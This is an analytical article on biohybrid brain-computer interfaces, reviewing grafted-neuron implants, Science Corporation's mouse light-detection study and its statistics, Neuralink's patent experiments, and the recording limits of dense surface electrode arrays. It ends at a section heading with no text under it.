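Researchers who read brain activity with a Utah array also don't know beforehand which neurons it will record. They ask the person to attempt a series of movements, record every channel at once and have a computer find the patterns that go with each movement. The same procedure should work for reading grafted neurons if their activity depends reliably on the brain's.

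Writing is much harder to calibrate. Lighting one neuron at a time and asking the patient what they notice would take 58 days without a break for a million neurons, at five seconds each. Lighting a single neuron might also produce nothing the patient could feel. A practical system would probably have to test groups of neurons and rely on the brain to learn what the new signals meant. The mice in Science's experiment learned in a similar way to link an artificial signal with a reward, but they only had to notice whether the light was on, which is much simpler than recognising a face or a word.

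The connections may also change after the computer has learned them. Hong and colleagues warn that a graft can create unintended circuits and that its synapses keep changing as it matures, so signals could become unreliable even if the cells and electrodes stayed healthy. They suggest software that adapts, as Casey Harrell's speech decoder did. That decoder could retrain itself by checking its output against his sentences. Software that sends signals into the brain would have no such check unless the patient kept reporting what they felt, or the chip could read the brain's response well enough to use that instead.

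Hong and colleagues also suggest guiding the growth with patterned surfaces, chemical gradients or channels. Several earlier devices used some form of guidance, with the cell bodies in quite different places.

### The neurotrophic electrode

The oldest of these devices is Philip Kennedy's neurotrophic electrode, first implanted in a person in 1996. It is a hollow glass cone with fine gold wires inside and no transplanted neurons. A surgeon places it in the cortex, and growth-promoting substances encourage the patient's own neurons to send fibres into it while their cell bodies stay in the brain. Science plans the reverse, with cell bodies in the device and fibres growing into the brain.

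The first recipient was a woman with late-stage ALS. According to the review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*, she learned to move a cursor up and down almost as soon as the signal stabilised. The implant worked for 76 days, until the last days of her life.

The best evidence that such a connection can last comes from a man who had a brainstem stroke at 16 and could communicate only with his eyes. He received the electrode in 2004, when he was 22. *Histological Confirmation of Myelinated Neural Filaments* reports that it still recorded neural activity ten years later, when he became too ill to continue. He died 13 years after the operation, and the researchers then found axons inside the cone, some with the insulating sheath of healthy fibres, and no scarring in the tissue they examined there. The electrode never needed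 replacing, although the electronics under his scalp were replaced three times.

This gives some reason to hope that Science's connections could stabilize after an initial period of growth. But it is only one case, and Kennedy, who carried out the recordings, owned 98% of the common stock in the company behind the electrode. The man's implant had only two recording channels. His brain also had no foreign cells to reject, whereas the brains of Science's recipients would.

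### Living electrodes and a guided nerve

D. Kacy Cullen, Mijail Serruya and colleagues take a different approach with "living electrodes". In the laboratory, they put clusters of neurons at one or both ends of a thin column of soft gel and let the axons grow through its centre. They then insert the whole column into the brain. *Bioactive Neuroelectronic Interfaces* and later work from the group describe electronics that stay on the brain's surface, but the column still has to pierce the cortex.

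In *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons*, the position of the cell bodies in the column depends on the direction of the signal. For writing, lamps on the surface activate a cluster at the top, whose axons run down to neurons in the middle of the cortex. For reading, deeper brain neurons form synapses with a second cluster at the bottom, and axons carry its activity up to light sensors on the surface. The column would avoid the problem of shallow fibres by taking the connection straight to the right depth.

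Adewole, Struzyna and colleagues (2021), in *Development of optically controlled "living electrodes" with long-projecting axon tracts*, showed in a dish that light at one end of a column could trigger activity at the other. They also recorded activity in columns transplanted into rats. The rats' brains showed fairly mild inflammation and signs of new synapses, but the experiment did not show an animal using the column to send or receive information. Cullen's group is still developing the method, and Burrell, Tien and colleagues (2026), in *Optogenetic-enabled biomanufacturing of long-projecting motor tracts for neural reconstruction*, used light to speed up axon growth in tracts intended for repair.

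In *An implantable biohybrid nerve model towards synaptic deep brain stimulation*, Sifringer, Fratzl and colleagues at ETH Zurich tried to guide the axons more tightly. They placed balls of about 800 neurons in 16 wells, each with an electrode underneath. Tiny openings let the axons out but kept the cell bodies in. The axons then merged into one artificial nerve more than 3 millimetres long, which the team hopes to direct to the visual part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The cell bodies would stay on the surface, as in Science's design, but the axons would all follow one path to a chosen target.

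Guiding the axons worked better than sending signals through them. In the most successful of three samples, seven of the 16 wells produced spikes in the nerve when stimulated, and some of those spikes also spread into other wells. In the other two samples, which were younger, the numbers were six and one. Poor growth can't explain most of the failures in the best sample, because when the researchers stimulated the nerve, spikes travelled back into 13 of the 16 wells. The nerve contained up to 1,200 axons but could carry no more than 16 separately controlled signals, so the fibre count can be a misleading guide to its capacity.

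When the team placed the device on mouse brains, the neurons stayed active for more than 22 days. But Hong and colleagues report that the axons degenerated after about five days, with signs of rejection, and that the team has not shown that the neurons formed synapses with the brain.

### Organoid grafts

The strongest evidence that a graft can both send and receive signals comes from organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human stem cells. A surgeon implants the tissue, including its cell bodies, inside an animal's cortex. Blood vessels then grow in from the host, and fibres grow in both directions between the graft and the brain.

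*Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids* describes such grafts in newborn rats that lacked part of the immune system. The human neurons received connections from the rats' brains and responded to sensory signals. They also sent axons throughout the brain, and activating them with light could make the rats seek a reward. The grafts therefore exchanged signals with the brain in both directions, as Science's neurons would need to. However, a newborn brain is still forming many of its connections, and these neurons did not have to grow through the pia from a chip.

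Adult brains can accept grafts as well. Wilson, Thunemann and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal monitoring of human cortical organoids implanted in mice*, placed human organoids in the cortex of adult mice and laid 16 transparent electrodes on top. About three weeks later, the electrodes over the graft recorded field potentials in response to a visual stimulus. Field potentials can spread from the surrounding cortex, so they would not prove on their own that the graft had responded, but the researchers also recorded spiking after the stimulus and found synapses running in both directions between the graft and the brain. Another review, *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair*, describes grafts in adult mice in which many human neurons responded selectively to flashing lights or striped patterns.

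Wilson and colleagues recorded signals that travelled from the eye through the brain and the graft to an electrode. This is the closest published match to how Science's device would read the brain, but the experiment did not pair each neuron with its own electrode, so it provides little evidence about the strong, separate signals that Science expects from its chip.

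## What have the experiments in mice shown?

Science Corporation has published one full animal experiment on its biohybrid design. In November 2024, Brown and colleagues, all company employees, reported that some mice could tell when light activated the neurons in a chip on their cortex. The company called the experiment an early feasibility study, done "to convince ourselves this could work". Two years later, Inside BCI still described it as a preprint, and no journal version or follow-up with new data seems to have appeared.

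The other, older experiments with neurons laid on the cortex are described in the Neuralink patent that names Hodak and Mardinly as inventors, so the two sets of results come partly from the same people. No outside group has yet reported repeating either set of experiments.

### From 90,000 neurons to about 60,000

The day after filling a batch of chips, Brown and colleagues stained the cells' nuclei and counted the wells that contained one. The average across 23 chips was 77%, or about 90,000 cells in a chip with 118,000 wells. The count requires killing the cells, so the researchers implanted other chips, filled the same way, in adult mice. Three weeks after surgery, they looked at 13 of these chips through the glass on top. On average, 52% of the wells, or about 61,000, held a fluorescently labeled neuron.

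Dividing 52 by 77 suggests that about two-thirds of the cells survived. This is a rough estimate, because nobody counted the same chip before and after surgery. It could easily be too low, since a well holding a healthy but unlabelled neuron would have looked empty. The implants also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, so a chip with labelled neurons in only 30% of its wells would not have been unusual.

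Brown and colleagues put survival at about 50%, whereas usually fewer than a quarter of neurons survive when researchers inject them into the brain through a needle. The needle tears blood vessels, and cells in the middle of an injected clump are probably short of oxygen. A chip on the brain's surface avoids most of that damage and spreads the cells in a single layer.

The mice were also unlikely to reject the cells. The neurons came from embryos of the same inbred strain, whose members are almost genetically identical, so the researchers did not need drugs to suppress the immune system. Brown and colleagues think this source may have been a key factor in the cells' survival, and they say it is not an option for patients. The survival figure is therefore best taken as showing how well the cells can survive with the chip when rejection is hardly a problem.

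In three mice, the researchers gave the grafted neurons a calcium indicator, a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. After three weeks, the neurons were firing while the mice ran on a treadmill, and different groups fired at different times. This shows that the cells were alive and mature enough to signal, but not that they had connected with the brain, because neurons in a dish also fire spontaneously.

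The usual way to look for connections is to slice and stain the cortex under the chip, but this mostly failed because the chip stuck to the brain and tore the tissue when the researchers removed it. They relied instead on a behavioural test. If a mouse could use the activity of its graft to earn water, some kind of signal had to be passing between the graft and the brain.

### The light-detection task

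The researchers put a thirsty mouse in a box with three holes in one wall. The mouse started each trial by poking its nose into the middle hole. On some trials, an optical fibre sent ten flashes of blue light into the implant over about half a second. A lamp at the middle hole came on in every trial to hide any glimpse of these flashes. The mouse then had to choose a side hole, with water available on the left if there had been flashes and on the right if there had not. Every 30 trials, software adjusted the mix of the two trial types so that a mouse could not do well by always going to its favourite side.

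Sessions lasted 30 minutes or about 100 trials. Training ended when a mouse passed two sessions in a row, or after 21 sessions. The slowest successful mouse with light-sensitive neurons in its own brain had needed 13 sessions.

Brown and colleagues trained five groups:

| Group | What could respond to the light | Mice that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Opsin in the mouse's own neurons, no graft | Neurons in the cortex | 6 of 7 |
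| Graft with opsin | Neurons in the chip | 5 of 9 |
| Calcium indicator in the mouse's own neurons, no graft | Nothing | 0 of 4 |
| Empty chip, soaked in the opsin virus and washed | Nothing, unless virus had leaked into the brain | 0 of 4 |
| Graft without opsin | Nothing | 0 of 4 |

The three groups at the bottom each tested a different way a mouse might succeed without using the graft. Mice with only a calcium indicator received the same flashes, so they could have passed if they saw the light, felt its warmth or heard the equipment. The empty chip was a control for the virus that carried the opsin gene into the cells. If some of the virus had stayed on the chip and infected the brain, the mouse's own neurons might have responded to the light. The graft without opsin tested whether having extra neurons on the cortex was enough by itself. None of the 12 control mice passed.

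After the operation, the researchers checked the mice for light-sensitive cells and trained only those that had them. The success rate of five out of nine in the main group therefore applies to mice whose graft had visibly survived, not to all the mice that had the operation.

### What a mouse had to do to pass

The share of correct answers can be misleading, because a mouse that always goes left will get every trial with flashes right. Brown and colleagues used d′ ("d-prime") instead, a standard measure of how well an animal tells two situations apart:

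d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

H is the hit rate, the share of flash trials in which the mouse went left. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of trials without flashes in which it went left. The function Z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A mouse that ignores the light has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so its d′ is 0 whichever side it prefers.

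To pass, a mouse needed a d′ above 1.25 in two consecutive sessions. A mouse with 80% hits and 30% false alarms would score 0.84 − (−0.52), or about 1.37, and pass. With 70% hits and the same false alarm rate, it would score 1.05 and fail. A mouse with no preference for either side would need to be right about 73% of the time.

A mouse is very unlikely to pass by luck. In a session of 100 trials, half with flashes, a guessing mouse would usually score within about 0.25 of zero. The pass mark is five times as far from zero, and the mouse had to beat it twice in a row. So the five successful mice in the main group almost certainly detected something that coincided with the flashes. It is less certain that the signal came from the graft, and nine animals are too few to tell how often a graft would work.

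### How firm is five out of nine?

Brown and colleagues report two statistical tests on the pass rates. One uses Fisher's exact test to compare the grafted mice with the mice that had opsin in their own neurons. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if both groups had the same chance of success. That probability was 0.3, so the difference between 5 of 9 and 6 of 7 could easily be chance. But with only 16 mice, the test would miss quite a large difference, so the result is not evidence that the graft worked as well as the brain's own neurons.

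The other test compares all five groups at once and gives a probability below 0.005. This means that the groups differed somewhere, which was likely anyway because mice with opsin in their own cortex were expected to pass. In a recalculation from the pass rates, those mice account for about 42% of the test statistic and the grafted mice for only about 7%. Most of the rest comes from the zero pass rates in the control groups.

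A more useful comparison, which the paper does not include, is between the graft with opsin and the devices that lacked something. Fisher's test on the published counts gives the following two-sided results:

- Against a single control group of four, the probability is about 0.10, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05.
- Against the two groups with control devices combined (0 of 8), it is about 0.03.

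Combining the two groups is reasonable because both had the same operation and the same kind of chip. But the choice to combine them was made after seeing the results, so 0.03 is weaker evidence than it would be if the grouping had been planned in advance. Adding the four mice with no device gives about 0.006, although those mice had different surgery and are a poorer match.

The main problem is that the control groups were small. Zero successes in four animals is compatible with a true success rate as high as 60%, and five successes in nine grafted mice is compatible with a rate from about 21% to 86%. Testing another eight or ten mice with an opsin-free graft would have made the result much more secure, and would have cost little compared with developing the chip.

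The comparison of learning speed has the same weakness. The five grafted mice that passed took 9.6 days on average, about the same as the 9.5 days for mice with opsin in their own neurons. This average leaves out the four grafted mice that never passed, so it shows only that when a graft worked, the mouse learned to use it about as quickly as the other mice learned to use a signal from their own cortex.

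It is not clear why those four failed. They had about as many labelled neurons in their wells as the mice that succeeded, so a shortage of surviving cells can't explain their failure. Their grafts may have made fewer connections, or the fibre may have pointed at a poorly connected part of the chip. Some mice may also just be bad at the task, since one of the seven with opsin in its own neurons failed too.

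### A quarter of a bit per second

Brown and colleagues also estimated how quickly information reached the mice. Their measure was the bit rate, which combines speed and accuracy and is widely used to compare BCIs, as Arslan and Sinha explain in *Information Transfer Rate in BCIs* (2023). One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The nine grafted mice averaged 0.25 bits per second in their best sessions, or one such answer every four seconds, and the highest rate was about 0.7. These figures exclude the time between trials.

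The formula printed in the paper appears to be wrong. Brown and colleagues say they used a definition by Wolpaw, and they cite *Analysis of bit-rate definitions for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Kronegg, Voloshynovskyy and Pun, 2005). For a choice between two options, Wolpaw's formula is

bits per trial = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of correct answers. The paper instead prints

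bits per trial = p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and divides by the average length of a trial. The two versions agree at 50% correct, where both give 0, and at 100%, where both give 1. In between, the printed version is too high:

| Correct answers | Wolpaw's formula | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.57 |

This may only be a typo in the methods section. If the researchers did use the printed version, the bit rate for a mouse that was right 75% of the time would be about a third too high. The number of mice that passed would not change, because the pass mark depended on d′.

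Using each mouse's best session matters more. A mouse that guessed through 21 sessions of 100 trials would typically get about 59% right in its best one, which the printed formula converts to 0.07 bits per trial. A small positive bit rate is therefore not evidence that a mouse detected anything. The average of 0.25 also includes the four mice that failed, and the standard deviation was almost as large, at 0.24.

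The task used a single light for the whole graft, so it could never deliver more than one bit per trial. With trials lasting about a second, 0.7 bits per second is close to the most a mouse could achieve, so the low rate is not much of a criticism of the graft. To find out how much more the graft could carry, the researchers would have to light different parts of it and see whether the mouse could tell them apart.

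### What did the mice detect?

Nobody measured how many grafted neurons fired. Brown and colleagues suggest that the flashes could have produced hundreds of thousands of spikes, as would be expected if most of the 61,000 neurons responded to each of the ten flashes. But the fibre was 0.4 millimetres wide, and the chip was 5 millimetres across. If the beam had spread to 1 millimetre by the time it reached the cells, it would have directly lit about 3% of the chip, with around 1,900 surviving neurons. Scattered light would have reached others, so the number that fired was probably between these extremes.

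Even 1,900 might be plenty, because in earlier experiments by other researchers, mice could detect the activation of as few as several hundred of their own neurons. A graft with weak or patchy connections might therefore pass the test, and Brown and colleagues accept that their results do not show how well the graft had joined the brain.

They also can't show that the signal crossed synapses. When many neurons fire together, they release potassium and other substances into the surrounding fluid, and these can affect nearby cells without any synapse. A mouse might learn to notice that. It would still be using its graft, but a signal that spreads to every cell in the area would be of little use to a device that has to send thousands of separate messages. Recording from the brain's own neurons during the flashes would have helped, because a synapse passes a spike to a particular cell within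 a few milliseconds.

Stray virus is a less likely explanation, but the controls do not quite exclude it. The few labelled cell bodies in the upper cortex might have been brain cells infected by the virus. Brown and colleagues saw no labelled cells under the empty chips, and none of those four mice passed. However, a chip full of cells may retain more virus during washing than an empty one. Giving the neurons their opsin gene without a virus would avoid the problem, and Neuralink's researchers had already done that.

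The experiment also can't show how long the connection lasted. Training stopped once a mouse had passed twice, typically less than two months after its operation. The researchers did not report testing whether mice could still detect the graft months later.

### Neuralink's earlier experiments

In the mouse experiments in Neuralink's patent, researchers dripped a suspension of neurons from mouse embryos onto the exposed cortex of adult mice, without using a chip with wells. They let the cells settle and sealed them under glass. The cells formed a new layer above layer 1, the outermost layer of the cortex, so the patent calls it "layer zero". According to Inside BCI, the new layer doubled in thickness over two weeks and then stayed stable. Its activity began as slow waves across all the cells and looked like that of ordinary cortex after about four weeks.

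The most valuable result concerns reading activity from grafted neurons, which Science's published study did not test. The researchers trained 11 mice to control a tone with their grafted neurons. Under a microscope, they chose four neurons that glowed clearly when active and divided them into two groups. Software subtracted one group's activity from the other's and raised the tone's pitch as the difference grew. If the mouse raised the tone to its highest pitch within 30 seconds, it received water. It then had to lower the tone again before starting another trial.

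This was a better test than asking the mouse to make its graft more active overall, because a general rise in activity, which excitement might cause, would largely cancel out in the subtraction. The researchers set the target so that the neurons' ordinary fluctuations would have reached it in 15% to 25% of trials, and they used this as the chance level. As a group, the mice did better than chance from the third day. Nine other mice, which controlled the tone with neurons in their own cortex, first did so on the fourth day.

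Two further tests make it more likely that the mice were controlling the tone deliberately. When the researchers played a recorded tone unrelated to the neurons' activity, the group's success fell to chance, although two mice still did well. Success also dropped when the researchers reversed the rule so that the lowest pitch earned water, and it recovered when they restored the original rule. The mice therefore needed feedback tied to their neurons' activity, and they had learned a particular goal.

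However, the mice performed unevenly, meeting the researchers' criterion in 40 of 86 sessions. They may also have used a trick, such as a slight movement that happened to affect the right neurons. The researchers saw no such movement on video but could not rule it out. Such a trick would hardly matter for a BCI, because information about the movement would still have had to travel from the brain to the graft.

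The results for sending signals into the brain were weaker than Science's. The researchers gave another set of grafts an opsin and trained seven mice with these grafts to detect light. Three passed, after 21 days on average, with an easier pass mark (a d′ of 1 instead of 1.25). All six mice with opsin in their own neurons passed, in about half the time, and none of five mice without opsin did. Fisher's test on 3 of 7 against 0 of 5 gives a p-value of about 0.20, so these numbers would be unconvincing on their own. The 21-day average also implies that at least one grafted mouse needed more than three weeks, the point at which the researchers counted the control mice as having failed.

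The patent's account of this task is also inconsistent. In one place, the mouse chooses between left and right after blue light, with no penalty for a mistake. In another, it has to lick or hold back after amber light, and a wrong lick is punished with a puff of air in the face. The researchers may have used both versions, but the result is hard to judge without knowing which mice did which version.

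The experiment does help address the concern about stray virus, because Neuralink's team used a brief electrical pulse to get the new genes into the neurons before transplanting them, then added an enzyme to destroy leftover DNA. That makes it unlikely that the brain's own cells became light-sensitive. However, only about 11% of the neurons took up the genes, and the patent attributes the four failures to this. Science's later results fit that explanation, since at least half of its wells held a labelled neuron and its mice learned in less than half the time. But Science had also changed the device, so the improvement may have other causes.

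Neuralink's team could examine the cortex under its grafts more thoroughly than Science's could. Branches from the grafted cells reached into the top of the cortex and carried the small spines on which neurons usually receive input. Proteins from the sending and receiving sides of a synapse lay next to each other there and along grafted axons deeper in the cortex. This is good evidence that synapses had formed in both directions, but it is indirect because the researchers did not record a signal crossing one.

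Brown and colleagues call their study the first use of a biohybrid implant in a BCI task, which is true only if a biohybrid implant has to include a manufactured part that holds the cells. Neuralink's mice had already controlled a tone through a graft, as described in an application that came out in March 2023.

The team also replaced the mouse neurons with human ones made from stem cells, as Science would have to do for patients. According to the patent, the human cells provoked a massive immune reaction around the graft, and mice need immune suppression to accept them. A patient's reaction might be milder, because human neurons are more foreign to a mouse than to another person. The result is still a reason not to rely on survival figures from genetically matched mice.

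### What Neuralink's patent claims

A patent protects what its numbered claims describe, which can be broader or narrower than its experiments. Neuralink's patent has 18 claims, and Inside BCI identifies five that don't depend on any other claim. Claim 1 covers a complete loop, with neurons from outside the body grafted onto the cortex, a camera to read them, a light source to activate them and a processor to connect the camera and light source. Of the other four, one covers a graft that a camera reads, one covers a graft that light activates, and two cover cells tethered to electrodes.

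Under the other claims, the graft can be about 50 micrometres to 1 millimetre thick and can lie over any of the four main lobes of the brain. The cells can come from cultured stem cells, and the recipient can be a person with impaired movement, sight, hearing, taste or smell. Neuralink's original claim 1 was much broader. It covered any graft of neurons on the cortex that responded to an outside stimulus with a detectable signal, and it did not mention a camera or a light source.

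Science Corporation's published design relies on lights and electrodes, so it most closely matches the patent's claim on activating a graft with light and the two claims on tethered cells. The company does not mention a camera, which claim 1 requires. In the patent's description, "tethered" means attached or joined to an electrode or pad, for example chemically. Science says its neurons are "anchored to the device", but it has not explained in detail what holds them there.

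The patent's electrode claims cover much more than Neuralink's team tested. In the patent's only tethering experiments, the team grew neurons on a coated, electrically conductive surface in a dish.

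## What can 520 electrodes on the brain's surface record?

Without grafted neurons, Science's sensor will mostly record field potentials from the patient's own cortex. These can show when a patch of cortex becomes active and sometimes what the person is doing, but rarely the activity of a single neuron. Other groups have decoded a few words and hand movements from surface arrays during brain surgery, which is good reason to expect usable signals from Science's device too.

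### What reaches the surface

A neuron's spike lasts about a millisecond, and its voltage fades within about 100 micrometres. In people, the outermost layer of the cortex is roughly 250 micrometres thick and contains very few cell bodies, so an electrode on the surface is usually out of range of individual neurons. It mostly picks up the slower currents that flow when synapses are active. These last for tens of milliseconds, long enough to overlap. Many of the large neurons in the cortex also stand side by side, at right angles to the surface, so their currents add together instead of cancelling.

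The total voltage an electrode records from many neurons depends on their timing. If 10,000 neurons each contribute one unit of voltage at the same moment, the total is 10,000 units. If their contributions rise and fall independently, they partly cancel, and the total is typically about √10,000, or 100 units. Slow rhythms that many neurons share therefore dominate a raw surface recording, even though they reveal little about any small patch of cortex.

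Faster signals are weaker but more local. Researchers filter the recording to keep the "high gamma" band, from about 70 to 150 cycles per second, and track how its power changes. Duraivel, Rahimpour and colleagues (2023) note in *High-resolution neural recordings improve the accuracy of speech decoding* that this power closely follows the combined firing of nearby neurons. It shows how active those neurons are as a group, but not which of them fired. In the team's recordings at Duke University, high gamma power started to rise up to a second before a person spoke, and adding slower signals did not improve the speech decoding.

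Researchers have occasionally recorded spikes from the brain's surface. But *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface* (2025) reports no large-scale spiking from BISC, a chip developed at Columbia University, although its electrodes are only 14 micrometres wide and its circuits are fast enough to capture spikes. Science's sensor would lie in the same position, so it is unlikely to do much better.

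### Depth, contact and electrode size

The deeper a source of activity lies, the more its signal has spread sideways by the time it reaches the surface. A simple model treats a small active patch as a vertical pair of opposite currents at depth h in uniform tissue. The voltage at a sideways distance x, compared with the voltage directly above the patch, is then

V(x) / V(0) = (1 + x²/h²)^(−3/2)

This falls to half at x ≈ 0.77h, which is about 0.23 millimetres to the side for a patch 0.3 millimetres down and about 1.15 millimetres for one 1.5 millimetres down. Real cortex has layers and folds that the model ignores, but packing electrodes closely should still help to separate shallow sources much more than deep ones.

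The voltage directly above the patch also falls with the square of the distance. If half a millimetre of fluid got between the sensor and the brain, a patch 0.3 millimetres down would be 0.8 millimetres from the nearest electrode. Its signal would shrink to about a seventh and spread nearly three times as far. Duraivel and colleagues attribute their weakest results to poor contact in one patient, in whom 63 of 128 electrodes showed a clear high-gamma response to speech, compared with 111 in each of two others with the same array. A stiff chip on curved cortex could easily make poor contact too.

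Electrode size matters because an electrode averages the voltage across its whole surface. The Duke team simulated larger electrodes by averaging the signals from neighbouring small ones, and decoding got worse as the simulated electrodes grew.

Very small electrodes also have drawbacks. Precision Neuroscience, a New York company that makes a flexible surface array, tested diameters from 20 to 200 micrometres. In *Minimally invasive implantation of scalable high-density cortical microelectrode arrays*, Hettick and colleagues (2025) found that smaller electrodes picked up more distinct high-frequency signals, but had higher impedance (resistance to alternating current), which tends to add noise, and were harder to manufacture consistently. The company settled on 50 micrometres for recording, with the electrodes 0.4 millimetres apart.

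### How far apart would Science's electrodes be?

Science does not appear to have published the sensor's dimensions, and "pea-sized" is too vague for a calculation. Suppose the electrodes fill a square 5 millimetres on each side. The average spacing d for n electrodes in an area A is

d = √(A/n) = √(25/520) ≈ 0.22 millimetres

At average neuron density, about 3,800 neurons would lie beneath each electrode's share of the cortical surface. The spacing between electrodes scales with the assumed size of the array, from 0.13 millimetres for a 3-millimetre square to 0.35 millimetres for an 8-millimetre one. The closest published match is an earlier Precision module with 529 electrodes. Based on Hettick and colleagues' dimensions, it covers about 48 square millimetres, roughly 7 millimetres on each side, with electrodes 0.3 millimetres apart.

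The electrodes in the standard grids that surgeons use to map the brain are about 10 millimetres apart. At the assumed size, Science's entire sensor would fit in the space between four neighbouring electrodes.

### When do extra electrodes stop helping?

An extra electrode is useful only if it records something its neighbours don't. In the Duke recordings, the correlation between high-gamma signals was below 0.2 for electrodes 10 millimetres apart and about 0.6 for those less than 2 millimetres apart. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two signals have in common, so the closer electrodes shared about 36% of their variation. The rest was specific to each electrode, though some of it was probably noise.

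A better test is to remove electrodes and see whether a decoder gets worse. Duraivel and colleagues did this with data from two patients. With the remaining electrodes 4 to 10 millimetres apart, the decoder typically identified 20% to 35% of speech sounds, compared with 55% to 60% for the full array. It reached 95% of the full array's accuracy only when the spacing was below about 1.5 millimetres. The full array's electrodes were 1.33 millimetres apart, so the researchers couldn't test whether even closer spacing would improve accuracy further.

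In Precision's experiments in pigs, Hettick and colleagues touched different spots on a pig's snout and had a decoder work out which spot it was. With eight spots, the decoder was right 93% of the time on average across four pigs, and a quarter of the electrodes, 0.8 millimetres apart, did about as well. With 14 spots in one pig, accuracy kept rising as electrodes were added, reaching 84% with all 1,024, against 7% for guessing. The useful electrode spacing therefore depends on how fine a distinction the decoder has to make.

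The Columbia researchers tested the smallest spacings. They recorded from 1,024 electrodes in a patch of a monkey's visual cortex less than a millimetre wide while the monkey looked at dots in different places. A decoder located the dots more accurately at the full density (electrodes 0.028 millimetres apart) than at a quarter of that resolution. The widest spacing they tested was 0.222 millimetres, almost exactly the spacing assumed here for Science's sensor.

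That suggests 520 electrodes in 25 square millimetres would not be too many, at least over visual cortex. But spacing the electrodes farther apart also reduces their number. At a spacing of 0.222 millimetres, only about 16 of the 1,024 would remain in such a small patch, and a decoder with fewer electrodes can average out less noise. Some of the benefit of closer spacing may therefore have come from having more electrodes rather than from recording finer detail. Visual cortex is also arranged in an unusually orderly map, so the result may not carry over to areas that control speech or movement.

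Rearranging the spacing formula gives the number of electrodes needed to cover the assumed 25 square millimetres:

| Spacing below which extra electrodes add nothing | Electrodes needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 millimetres | About 11 |
| 0.4 millimetres | About 156 |
| 0.22 millimetres | About 520 |

Nobody has shown which row applies to people. If human speech cortex had no useful detail finer than 1.5 millimetres, a dozen electrodes over the same area would do almost as well as Science's 520.

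For most practical uses, the sensor's small area would be a more serious limit. Duraivel and colleagues found that decoding improved as the array covered more cortex. In one patient, the patch that carried the most information about consonants made with the lips was about 73 square millimetres, nearly three times the sensor's assumed area. A small sensor could sit entirely within that patch and record little activity related to the tongue. The same 520 electrodes spaced 0.4 millimetres apart would cover 83 square millimetres, which would probably suit a speech implant better. Dense packing makes more sense as preparation for the biohybrid implant, whose electrodes must be close together to match its neurons.

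### Decoding speech and movement during surgery

The Duke team recorded from four awake patients. Three were having surgery for movement disorders and had arrays of 128 electrodes, which the surgeons slid through the small hole already made in the skull. The fourth was having a tumour removed and had an array of 256. The patients listened to short made-up words and repeated them, while a decoder classified each sound as one of nine possibilities. The experiment took at most 15 minutes and produced no more than 90 seconds of speech from each patient.

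The decoder identified 50% of the first sounds correctly on average and 57% in the best patient, compared with 11% for guessing. In an easier test with four vowels, it got 71% right, compared with about 37% for recordings from standard clinical electrodes. Those recordings came from different people, who had epilepsy, so the electrodes may not explain the whole difference.

Precision's first human study involved five patients, some awake and some asleep. After training on four minutes of data with 54 utterances, its decoder could tell when a person was trying to speak with nearly 80% accuracy, according to Fierce Biotech's *Precision Neuroscience study explores 1st human recipients*. The decoder did not identify any words. In the published peer reviews of Hettick and colleagues, a reviewer objected that the array might only have detected a change in arousal. The researchers replied that they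 had not optimised the recordings for decoding words, and they toned down their claims.

Another reviewer pointed out that a different group had decoded a large vocabulary with a much sparser array of 253 electrodes, spread across the speech cortex of a woman with severe paralysis. That group also had far more time to train its decoder. Precision's modest result is therefore weak evidence about what its electrodes can do. The comparison does show that a high electrode count can't replace good coverage and plenty of training data.

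In a later study at Johns Hopkins, *Initial experience with the precision neuroscience Layer 7 micro-electrocorticography interface*, Lehner, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Precision's array on the motor cortex of four awake patients having tumours removed. Three used a joystick to move in different directions, and one repeated words. The team trained its decoders during the operation and used them in real time. Six of the researchers work for Precision.

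| Study | Electrodes per array | People tested | What the decoder had to identify | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duraivel and colleagues | 128 or 256 | 4 | First of several speech sounds, from 9 options | 50% on average |
| Lehner and colleagues, speech | 1,024 | 1 | One of 4 words | 77.5% |
| Lehner and colleagues, movement | 1,024 | 3 | One of 4 directions | 78% to 84% |

The scores do not show which array is better, because random guessing would be right 25% of the time with four options but only 11% with nine. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *To Advance Precision Surgery, Investigators Test New Brain-Computer Interface* (2026) makes the speech result sound broader than it was. It says the device helped "participants" express four words, but only one person did that task.

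The hardware findings are more relevant to Science. Between 954 and 990 of the 1,024 electrodes on each array gave usable recordings, which stayed stable while the surgeons removed the tumours, and nobody had an adverse event related to the device. The Johns Hopkins team could connect the array and start decoding in under 20 minutes, so a short recording session during surgery can produce meaningful results.

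Short sessions still leave little data for training. Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* describes a partial solution published in July 2026. The researchers aligned recordings from several patients and trained one decoder on all of them, which worked better than training a separate decoder for each person. Science could do the same if it recorded from several people doing the same task, although its much smaller sensor would have to sit on comparable parts of their brains.

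Science would be joining companies that have already tested surface arrays in dozens of patients. By October 2025, Precision Neuroscience had placed its array in more than 50 patients, and six US medical centres were testing it for up to 30 days at a time under an FDA clearance (Precision Neuroscience, 2025). INBRAIN Neuroelectronics has tested a surface array made with graphene, a form of carbon, during tumour operations. HospiMedica's *Flexible Graphene Cortical Interface Enables Real-Time Mapping During Tumor Surgery* (2026) reports that the company recruited ten patients and obtained complete data from eight.

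In an abstract for *The Fifth Bioelectronic Medicine Summit*, Lee, Tchoe and colleagues at the University of California San Diego describe electrodes suitable for human use with up to 4,096 recording channels. They mainly aim to map epilepsy, where surgeons need to find the tissue that starts a seizure and the healthy tissue around it. This requires fine detail and broad coverage, but it does not produce a decoding score comparable with those from Duke or Johns Hopkins.

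### Columbia's chip in pigs and monkeys

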